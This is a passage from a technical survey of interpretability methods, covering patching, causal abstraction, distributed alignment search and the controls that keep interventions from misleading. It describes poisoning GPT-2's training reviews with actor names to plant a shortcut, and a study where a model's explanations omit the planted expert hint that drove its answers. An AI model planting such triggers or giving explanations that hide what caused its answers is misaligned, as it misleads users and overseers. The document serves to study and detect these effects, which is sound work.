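Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used patching to trace a complete route from a misleading cue to a label. They used software to locate actors' names in IMDB film reviews, then turned the reviews into templates in which they could swap one name for another of the same gender. They inserted one actor's name into positive reviews only and another's into negative reviews only, changing about 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews. In one version, the actors were Morgan Freeman and Adam Sandler, chosen arbitrarily.

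They then trained GPT-2 to label each review by choosing between the tokens "A" for negative and "B" for positive. The test set had about 10,000 reviews, each in three versions. These are the average accuracies of four models:

| Review | Original name | Name from positive reviews | Name from negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84.1% | 96.8% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 69.9% | 33.4% | 87.4% |

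A misleading name lowered accuracy by 33 percentage points on average. The drop was 11 points when the names appeared in 0.1% of the training reviews and 72 points when they appeared in 1%.

To find the components responsible, Eshuijs and colleagues took 200 positive reviews containing the "negative" actor and made a second version of each with a neutral name of the same gender and number of tokens. They used *path patching*, which replaces one component's output with its value from the other version of the review, but only as input to chosen later components. They measured the difference between the scores of "A" and "B". As in the margin identity, a component with output $z$ contributes $z \cdot (w_A - w_B)$ directly to this difference, apart from the model's final rescaling.

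Three attention heads in the last two layers had the largest direct effects on the label. Attention heads are components that copy information from one token to another. The strongest, head 2 of layer 11, also attended more to the misleading name than to neutral names. None of the MLP layers, which process each token separately, had a notable direct effect. In a second round of patching, which traced what the heads received, the MLP layers mattered most, especially the first. Eshuijs and colleagues infer that the early MLP layers retrieve information associated with the name and that the heads carry it to the last token, where it pushes the model towards a label.

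They tested whether this route is sufficient and necessary. To test sufficiency, they ran reviews with a neutral name and patched only the route from the first MLP layer through the three heads to the output, using values from the run with the "negative" actor. In positive reviews, the actor's name lowered accuracy by 19.5 points, and the patch alone lowered it by 11.0, or 56% as much. In negative reviews, where the name helps, it raised accuracy by 16.6 points and the patch raised it by 11.4, or 69% as much.

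To test whether the error depends on the heads, they disabled them. The average loss from misleading names fell from 30 points to 6, while accuracy on reviews with their original names changed by less than one point. In positive reviews with the "negative" actor, the loss fell from about 20 points to 1. The heads seem close to necessary for this error, while the route through the first MLP layer is only partly sufficient. This is probably because other MLP layers also supply the heads with information about the name. Disabling the heads blocks that information too, but the patch didn't include it.

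The general pattern of early MLP layers and late attention heads held in reruns with four pairs of actors, but some details varied. Head 2 of layer 11 was among the three strongest heads for three pairs but not for the fourth. The rarer the names were in training, the more components were involved. The study covers one kind of cue in one small model, and Eshuijs and colleagues warn that later heads can compensate for disabled ones.

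The results also led to a detection method, which finds the heads that contribute most to one label and divides each head's contribution among the tokens it copied from. In tests on the inserted names, this method separated misleading names from neutral ones more clearly than two standard input-based methods did, and it needed only one run of the model per review. Neither the patching nor the detection method used the distance between the embeddings of two reviews.

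### Shifting images from one class to another

Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025), in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, tested directions by adding them to a network's hidden activations. For two image classes, A and B, they trained a linear classifier to separate activations that support A from those that support B. They then took images the network labelled B, moved their activations towards A along the direction the linear classifier had learned, and ran the remaining layers. They tried ten fixed distances and kept the one that gave A the highest probability. They counted a pair of classes as a success if A became the top prediction with an average probability above a threshold.

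| Network | Successful pairs, threshold 0.1 | Successful pairs, threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, trained to resist adversarial changes | 79.5% | 60.4% |
| ResNet34 for tissue images | 69.4% | 49.0% |
| ResNet50 | 34.3% | 29.5% |
| ResNet34 | 29.1% | 23.1% |

Before the shift, the average probability of A was at most 0.018, so many of these directions have a large effect. However, the counts use the best of ten distances, which raises them, and the test did not include random directions for comparison. Even with the best distance, about two-thirds of the pairs failed in the two ordinary ImageNet networks. A direction that separates two classes in the data evidently does not always move the network's decision from one to the other, just as a probe can find information that the network doesn't use.

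A successful shift shows that the network responds to a direction, but not which feature of an image normally moves the activations that way. Herdt and Otero Baguer looked for such a feature using two similar dog breeds. Image patches on the Alaskan malamute side of the boundary with Siberian huskies included grass and the tops of people's heads, so the researchers pasted a person into 60 images the network had labelled as huskies. The average probability of "husky" fell from 0.38 to 0.27, and that of "malamute" rose from 0.20 to 0.27. With a black shape in the same place instead, the averages were 0.34 and 0.19, so covering part of the picture doesn't explain the rise for malamutes. The person came from an image the network had labelled as a malamute, so some other property of that cut-out could have contributed.

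### Predicting every swap

Patching provides the strongest evidence when the experimenter predicts its results. In *causal abstraction*, the experimenter writes a simple high-level model of how the network reaches its answer and matches each of the model's variables to a part of the network. An *interchange intervention* then runs the network on a *base* input but sets one part to the value it takes on a *source* input. This is the same operation as patching, and Geiger and colleagues propose treating the terms as synonyms. In causal abstraction, however, the experimenter also makes the corresponding swap in the high-level model to predict the network's output.

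Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task on four shapes. The answer is "true" if the first two shapes and the last two shapes both form matching pairs, or if neither pair matches. The high-level model computes whether the first pair matches ($Y_1$), whether the second pair matches ($Y_2$), and whether $Y_1 = Y_2$.

| Run | Shapes | $Y_1$ | $Y_2$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | triangle, triangle, triangle, square | true | false | false |
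| Source | square, triangle, triangle, triangle | false | true | false |
| Base with $Y_1$ from the source | as in the base | false | false | true |

The answer to both inputs is "false", but the high-level model predicts that the swap will change it to "true", so a network that just copied the source's answer would fail. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand in which four units of the first hidden layer correspond to $Y_1$ and four to $Y_2$. Three shapes in four positions give 81 possible inputs, so there are $81^2 = 6{,}561$ pairs of base and source for each variable, and $81^3 = 531{,}441$ combinations when both variables are swapped from separate sources. The network's output matched the prediction for every swap.

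Trained networks rarely match predictions perfectly, so researchers report *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps for which the network gives the predicted output. This number needs a baseline. Suppose the invented website flags 90% of comments, and an analyst wrongly claims that the first coordinate carries the decision. The claim predicts that swapping the first coordinate gives each base comment the source comment's label. The swap actually leaves every label unchanged, so the prediction is correct whenever the two comments already share a label, which happens $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$ of the time for randomly chosen pairs. The false claim would therefore score 82% overall, but zero on swaps between comments with different labels.

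A variable in the high-level model usually doesn't correspond to a single unit. Distributed alignment search therefore learns a rotation of the hidden state, so that swapping a few of the rotated coordinates gives the results that the high-level model predicts. Geiger and colleagues also used this method to find the shape-matching algorithm in a network that had learned the task from examples. However, Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues that a complex enough mapping can match even a randomly initialised network to a chosen high-level model. A rotation is much less flexible, but the high-level model's predictions should still hold for swaps that the experimenter didn't use to find the rotation.

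## Which controls keep an intervention from misleading?

An intervention on a classifier's internal state can change the decision for a different reason than the experimenter assumes. It may act through a pathway that real inputs don't activate, or disturb the network so much that almost any disturbance of that size would have changed the label. Experimenters can catch many of these cases by patching the whole state at the same place and by repeating the experiment with a direction that has no claimed meaning. Neither control catches every case, so experimenters have to choose controls that test the alternative explanations.

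### Routes that real inputs leave unused

In the invented moderation classifier, one rewording moves a comment from $(10, 1)$ to $(1, 1)$, and the classifier flags both versions. Suppose an experimenter patches only the component of this movement along the diagonal direction $u = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The displacement is $d = (-9, 0)$, so the patch adds $(u \cdot d)\,u = (-4.5, -4.5)$. This moves the comment to $(5.5, -3.5)$, where the classifier allows it, although the full rewording did not change the decision.

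Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how such a patch works. The diagonal combines two directions. The first coordinate differs between the two versions, but the readout ignores it, so they would call it *disconnected*. The second affects the score but is the same in both versions, so they would call it *dormant*. Patching along the diagonal turns a difference in the disconnected coordinate into a change in the dormant one.

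Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. The model completes sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone, and the correct next word is "Mary". To choose it, the model tracks whether the repeated name came first or second. The researchers patched states between sentences with the names in opposite orders, which should make the model prefer the repeated name.

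The experimenters used distributed alignment search to look for the direction that carries this information. The method keeps the network's weights fixed and uses gradient descent to learn what to swap, as *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes. Here it adjusted a single direction to make the patched output match the experimenters' prediction as closely as possible.

The table shows how much each patch reduced the correct name's lead over the repeated one. A reduction of more than 100% means the repeated name came out ahead on average. The residual stream is the running state to which every layer adds its output.

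| What the patch replaces | Fall in the correct name's lead | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state inside one MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| One learned direction of that state | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after that layer | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One learned direction of the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

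In the MLP layer, changing the state along the learned direction cut the lead by almost half, but replacing the whole state slightly increased it. At least three-quarters of this state's dimensions have no effect on the layer's output, and most of the learned direction's effect depended on them. In the residual stream, the direction's effect did not mostly depend on a disconnected part of the state, which Makelov and colleagues defined there as a part that three attention heads known to perform the task don't read. They advise searching in the residual stream because everything earlier layers compute for a token has to pass through it.

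Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard the MLP direction as a fact about the network's geometry. They also argue that a good direction can fail the test of removing its disconnected part. In their example, a toy network from the original paper turns an input $x$ into the hidden state $(x, 0, x)$ and computes its output with the weights $(0, 2, 1)$. The third unit carries the signal. Removing the disconnected part of its direction leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and a patch with this vector has only 20% of the original effect.

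That figure comes from the vector's length, about 0.45, which enters the patch twice. If the vector is rescaled to length one, patching from the input 5 into the input 1 gives the state $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$ and the output 5, which is the whole effect. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the loss worse. The test still fails after this correction, because the suspicious direction in this network, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, also keeps its full effect. When a network has a single output, removing the disconnected part of any direction leaves the readout's own direction, and patching along that always gives the effect of the whole state. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP layer's output has 768 numbers.

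Wu and colleagues also object to the experiments. They regard a direction that changed 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything, since the model itself gets over 90% right. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a single component with this much influence matters, because three such components together would change the answer. In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues learned directions that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues point out that each of those directions was learned from a single pair of facts and was not tested on any others, so it may only mean "return the other prompt's answer".

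Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the MLP layer could also contain two real signals that normally cancel. They think this is unlikely, partly because they found an even stronger direction after replacing the layer's weights with random ones. Swapping the names changes the whole MLP state, but inserting that whole change doesn't reduce the correct name's lead, as the first row of the table shows. For explaining a changed decision, this result matters more than whether the two signals exist. The learned direction may show an effect the layer could have, but it is poor evidence that the layer has this effect without the intervention.

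### States that no input produces

Patching can also create a state unlike any that the network reaches on real inputs. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show that this is hard to avoid. Suppose the embeddings of one class fill a disc of radius $r$. Combining the first coordinate of the disc's rightmost point with the second coordinate of its topmost point gives a state $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre, outside the disc. They prove that some swap of coordinates between natural states will produce a state outside the natural range unless that range is a box with its sides parallel to the coordinate axes. In trained models, they found that three common methods, including distributed alignment search, all produced states that differed from natural states more than natural states differed from each other.

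An unnatural state is harmless for many purposes if the later layers ignore whatever makes it unnatural. For example, a layer may use only the sign of a coordinate, so an unusual combination of sizes has no effect. In other cases, the unnatural state activates parts of the network that are silent on real inputs. Grant and colleagues construct a network whose state has four numbers, $(p, q, r, s)$, and feeds three units:

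$$\max(0,\ 0.75p + 0.25q + 0.5s - 0.5), \quad \max(0,\ q - 0.5), \quad \max(0,\ p + q - r - s).$$

The network chooses class A if any unit is positive and class B otherwise. The average difference between the natural A states and the natural B states is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$, and the last two rows show the result of adding it to each B state.

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
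| Natural, $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Natural, $(0, 1, 1, 0)$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural, $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural, $(0, 0, 1, 1)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B state plus the difference, $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B state plus the difference, $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5)$ | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both B states become A, so both interventions succeed if judged only by labels. But the first result depends entirely on unit 3, which no natural state activates, so it is no evidence of how the network normally recognises class A. Grant and colleagues then add a third class and a number representing context. Tests in a single context would miss that the first patched state gives class A in some contexts and the third class in others, including contexts where no natural state would give the third class.

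Adding a penalty to distributed alignment search can keep patched states closer to natural ones. The search is penalised when a patched state is far from the average of natural states that already have the combination of feature values the patch should create. In a language model with seven billion parameters, a small penalty brought patched states closer to natural ones without reducing interchange intervention accuracy. In an artificial task with ten classes, directions learned with the penalty alone also worked better on classes that the search hadn't seen.

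Embedding distance is a sensible measure here because the claim is about how far a state lies from the natural ones. But Grant and colleagues warn that a smaller distance doesn't rule out a hidden route. A few large coordinates can also dominate the distance, as they do in many language models, and hide an unusual value in another coordinate. Experimenters should therefore also compare which units are active in patched and natural runs, and repeat the patch in several contexts.

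### When a part has a larger effect than the whole

Suppose a score has the weights $(1, 1)$ and an edit moves the embedding by $(1, -3)$. The whole edit lowers the score by 2, but patching the second coordinate alone lowers it by 3. If the score starts at 2.5, the whole edit leaves it at 0.5 and the decision stays the same, but the partial patch takes it to $-0.5$ and changes the decision.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, published in November, prove the general rule. To first order, meaning that the displacement is small enough for the network to respond almost linearly, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole:

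$$w \cdot d = w \cdot d_1 + w \cdot d_2 + \dots$$

Here $w$ is the gradient of the score. For a linear readout, $w$ is the weight vector and the rule is exact. A part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts move the score in the opposite direction, so a larger effect is not evidence that the part isolates a concept more cleanly.

A search over directions can enlarge the effect further. Patching along a direction $u$ of length one changes the score by $(w \cdot u)(u \cdot d)$. Over all directions, this quantity ranges from

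$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(w \cdot d - \lVert w \rVert \lVert d \rVert\right) \quad \text{to} \quad \tfrac{1}{2}\left(w \cdot d + \lVert w \rVert \lVert d \rVert\right),$$

or from $-3.24$ to $1.24$ in the example. A search that earns more reward for a larger fall will approach $-3.24$, whether or not the direction it finds stands for anything.

Distributed alignment search usually minimises cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability of the intended answer, which keeps falling as the patch pushes the model further towards that answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained single directions this way on 90 tasks in fourteen language models. At the final embedding, patching the learned direction had a larger effect than patching the whole state in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model. Its median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times that of the whole state, depending on the model. When they changed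 only the objective, to the squared difference from the whole state's effect, the learned effects differed from that target by a median of 3.0%, so most of the excess had come from the cross-entropy objective.

The pattern also held at earlier layers. In six small models, the learned direction had a significantly larger effect than the whole state at 16,489 of the 18,221 places Tanyel and Ayvaz tested. For example, for the word "cherished" in a film review, replacing the whole state at layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B had 9% of the effect of changing the whole input, while the learned direction had 86%. When they held the later heads' attention patterns fixed, 89% of the learned effect disappeared, so the direction had worked mainly by changing attention in a way that the real edit did not.

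Whole-state patching is a suitable reference because it involves no training that could favour large effects, and it transfers everything that differs between the two runs at the patched place. Before the final embedding, the comparison has to use the whole state at the same place, because other parts of the network also carry the change. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the learned effect as a multiple of the whole state's effect, with a confidence interval. If the whole state has no clear effect, they advise against reading the learned effect as evidence that the network uses that place. As a further check, they patch the place together with another part of the sentence, in case the two work only in combination.

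The ratio measures only the size of the effect. In the toy network that copies its input, the suspicious direction has exactly the same effect as the whole state, so it would pass this check. The direction that Makelov and colleagues defended in the residual stream has a larger effect than the whole state (140.7% against 123.6%), but this doesn't show that the direction is wrong. Patching part of the state can also be more selective than patching all of it. RAVEL, a benchmark of facts about things such as cities, tests whether a patch can change one attribute without changing the others. Whole-state patching fails that test because it copies every attribute.

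### Directions without the concept

Sometimes the procedure for finding a direction produces an effect by itself. To measure how much, an experimenter can run the same procedure with the concept removed, much as a placebo edit changes a text without changing the concept. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, a September paper, proposes two such control directions:

- A *shuffled-label direction* comes from the same fitting procedure after the experimenter has scrambled the labels of the concept.
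- A *covariance-matched direction* is random, but favours the directions in which the network's states vary most.

The paper tests whether a language model's explanation of its answer draws on what caused the answer. Before each multiple-choice question, the model read that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In the three main models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but the explanations rarely mentioned the expert. Eftekharizadeh fitted directions that predicted almost perfectly which option the expert had named. He then removed these directions from the model's state, or swapped in their values from a prompt where the expert named another option, and measured the change in the first word of the explanation. On this measure, 100% is the effect of actually changing the expert's choice.

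| Model and intervention | Effect of the real direction | Effect of the control directions | Size of the edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, removal | 0.28% | Shuffled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of it | Similar for real and shuffled |
| Qwen3-8B, removal | Indistinguishable from zero | 12.6 to 53.8 times as large | 1.5 to 3.5 times as large for the controls |
| Llama-3.2-1B, swap | 0.05% | Less than half as large | About 3 and 12 times as large for the real direction |

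The Llama-3.2-3B result is the most useful. The real direction had a clearly larger effect than the covariance-matched one, so a study with only that control would have reported a success. The shuffled-label direction shows that the fitting procedure could produce most of the effect without the right labels. Shuffling the labels also changes which pairs of options the procedure compares, so this control differs from the real direction in more than whether the labels are correct.

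The more dramatic ratios for Qwen3-8B are much weaker evidence because they divide by an effect close to zero and the control edits were larger. The swap in Llama-3.2-1B passed the paper's criterion, but the real direction was favored there by larger edits. Eftekharizadeh reports this problem alongside the pass and doesn't treat the pass as proof.

Removing directions of equal length can move an embedding by different amounts. In the invented classifier, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ both have length one, but removing the first from the comment at $(10, 1)$ moves the embedding by 10, while removing the second moves it by 1. The experimenter therefore has to measure how far each edit moved the embedding.

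Whole-state patching also needs this kind of control, because a state from any other input may disturb the output. Eftekharizadeh copied states from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation. The output moved by 0.194 when both runs had the same expert choice and by 0.189 when the choices differed, so almost all of the effect came from inserting a foreign state, regardless of what the expert had said. For a moderation classifier, the equivalent control would patch in the state from an equally rude comment with different wording.

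### Random directions, doses and side effects

A random direction is the simplest control, but it is easy to make too weak. Suppose the whole displacement lowers a score by 2 in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The effects of its perpendicular parts add up to the whole effect, so patching only the part along a random direction lowers the score by an average of $2/4096$, or about 0.0005. Almost any chosen direction would beat that. A fairer control adds a random vector of the same length as the real edit. Even then, a random vector has a typical cosine of only $1/64$ with the direction the readout uses, so a chosen direction with a cosine of 0.1 would have about six times the effect. Beating random vectors therefore shows that direction matters, but not that the named concept does.

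When an intervention changes a larger part of a state, the control should change a part with the same number of dimensions. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, divided GPT-2 Small's states into subspaces and tested whether the effect of changing one piece of information was concentrated in one of them. They scored this from 0 (evenly spread) to 1 (fully concentrated). Their method averaged 0.71, and a random division into subspaces of the same sizes averaged 0.21. They also divided each effect by the number of dimensions and by the variance in the subspace, because a subspace that varies more has more to transfer. On one of the five tests, dividing by variance lowered their method's score from 0.63 to 0.38.

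A *dose-response curve* shows how the output changes as the experimenter increases the strength of an intervention. With $\alpha$ for the strength, the new state is $h + \alpha d$, so 0 leaves the original state alone and 1 inserts the full change. In the invented earlier layer, where the score is $uv/10$, take the movement from $(10, 1)$ to $(-10, -1)$. The score along the way is

$$\frac{(10 - 20\alpha)(1 - 2\alpha)}{10} = (1 - 2\alpha)^2.$$

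The score starts at 1, falls to 0 halfway through the movement and returns to 1 at the end. Someone who tested only the full movement would conclude that it has no effect on the score.

Doses above 1 go beyond the difference between the two inputs, so an effect that appears only there doesn't explain why their labels differ. Grant and colleagues cite experiments that multiplied a feature's value by up to 15. The experimenter should choose the doses in advance, because in many networks the label will always change if the dose is raised far enough. Reversing the direction is another useful test. If adding it makes the classifier treat a comment as ruder, subtracting it should usually make the classifier treat the comment as more polite.

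An intervention may also change the decision by damaging the network. To check for this, the experimenter measures behaviour that should stay the same, such as accuracy on inputs without the feature and scores for unrelated labels. In the study of actor names in film reviews, disabling three attention heads barely affected accuracy on the original reviews, so general damage probably does not explain the result.

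### New inputs and searches over layers

A learned direction can fit accidental features of the inputs used to find it, so the experimenter should test it on different inputs. Makelov and colleagues tested theirs on new names, objects, places and sentence templates, and found that the search overfitted when its training sentences contained only a few names. In Eftekharizadeh's experiments on Llama-3.2-1B, removing the real direction had an effect of 0.18% on the inputs used to finalise the design, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. On the test inputs, however, the effect was $-0.06\%$ and the interval included zero.

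However, testing on new inputs doesn't remove an inflated effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz still found larger effects than those of the whole state in all 13 models when they used new templates for the task with two names. Training had produced a shift that worked on every such sentence, so the shift and its excess effect both transferred to the new ones.

Searching over layers can produce a lucky result for interventions, just as it can for distances. An experimenter who tests 32 layers and wants at most a 5% chance of any false success can divide 5% by 32 and test each layer at about the 0.16% level. This requires at least 639 random directions for comparison, because the real direction would have to rank first among 640. It is often easier to repeat the whole search with each control direction and compare the real direction's result at its best layer with each control's result at its own best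 layer. Then 99 controls are enough for a test at the 1% level.

Another control is to choose the layer before looking at any intervention results. Eftekharizadeh chose the layer where the expert's choice was easiest to predict from the state. This prevents researchers from picking the layer that gives the best result, but it favours layers close to the input, where the model has barely transformed the words of the prompt. A later layer may matter more for the output, so a negative result at the chosen layer doesn't rule out an effect at another.

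### Stating the assumptions

Even a well-controlled experiment supports a causal claim only under certain assumptions. Lin and Liu argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (May 2026) that researchers rarely state them. They report that none of the 30 papers in their larger audit had a section on identification assumptions, the conditions under which the evidence would establish the causal claim. But the two coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, type of method, venue and year, so the count can't show what the main texts contained. The coders also agreed only 57% of the time on how fully a paper disclosed its assumptions.

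In a smaller audit, Lin and Liu did search the main texts of ten papers. None had a dedicated section either, though six discussed some assumptions. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and one person coded them, so the result doesn't show how common the omission is, only that it occurs in well-known work on several methods.

They propose that a paper making a causal claim should do five things:

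- state in the abstract that the claim is causal;
- name the strategy that is supposed to establish it;
- list the assumptions;
- test at least one of them;
- explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed.

They list three assumptions for patching: the chosen components account for every causal route, the patch doesn't activate a dormant route, and the measured output reflects the behaviour of interest. The first is stronger than many claims need, because an experimenter can say that a component carries some of the change without assuming that it carries all of it.

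In the invented earlier layer, the heavy rewrite moved $(u, v)$ from $(10, 1)$ to $(4, -1)$. Patching $v$ alone also changed the label, so the experimenter could claim that the change in $v$ caused the new decision. This claim assumes that the later layers treat the patched state $(10, -1)$ as they would treat a state from a real comment. The experimenter could test this by looking for real comments with similar states and comparing the activity of the later layers. If there are none, the experimenter can conclude only that changing $v$ in this way can change the label.

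### Matching controls to rival explanations

| Rival explanation | Control | Result that would count against the original claim |
|---|---|---|
| The patch used a route that real inputs leave idle | Patch the whole state at the same place, and remove the part of the direction that later layers don't read | The effect disappears in either test |
| The patch created an unnatural state | Compare patched and natural states and their active units, and repeat the patch in other contexts | Units that are silent on real inputs produce the effect, or the effect depends on an unrelated context |
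| The training objective inflated the effect | Divide the learned effect by the whole state's effect | The ratio is well above 1, so the excess is not evidence about the network |
| The fitting procedure works without the concept | Fit a direction to shuffled labels | The shuffled direction has a similar effect |
| Any disturbance of this size would do | Add random and covariance-matched vectors, and measure the size of every edit | Equally large control edits have a similar effect |
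| Any foreign state would do | Patch in a state from an input with the same value of the concept | The output moves about as far |
| The effect needs an exaggerated dose | Measure a dose-response curve at strengths chosen in advance | The label changes only at doses well above 1 |
| The intervention damaged the network | Measure unrelated labels and inputs without the feature | Their scores or accuracy also change |
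| The direction fits only the inputs that produced it | Test it on new inputs with new wording | The effect shrinks or disappears |
| The best layer was a lucky find | Repeat the search over layers with control directions | The controls' best layers do as well |
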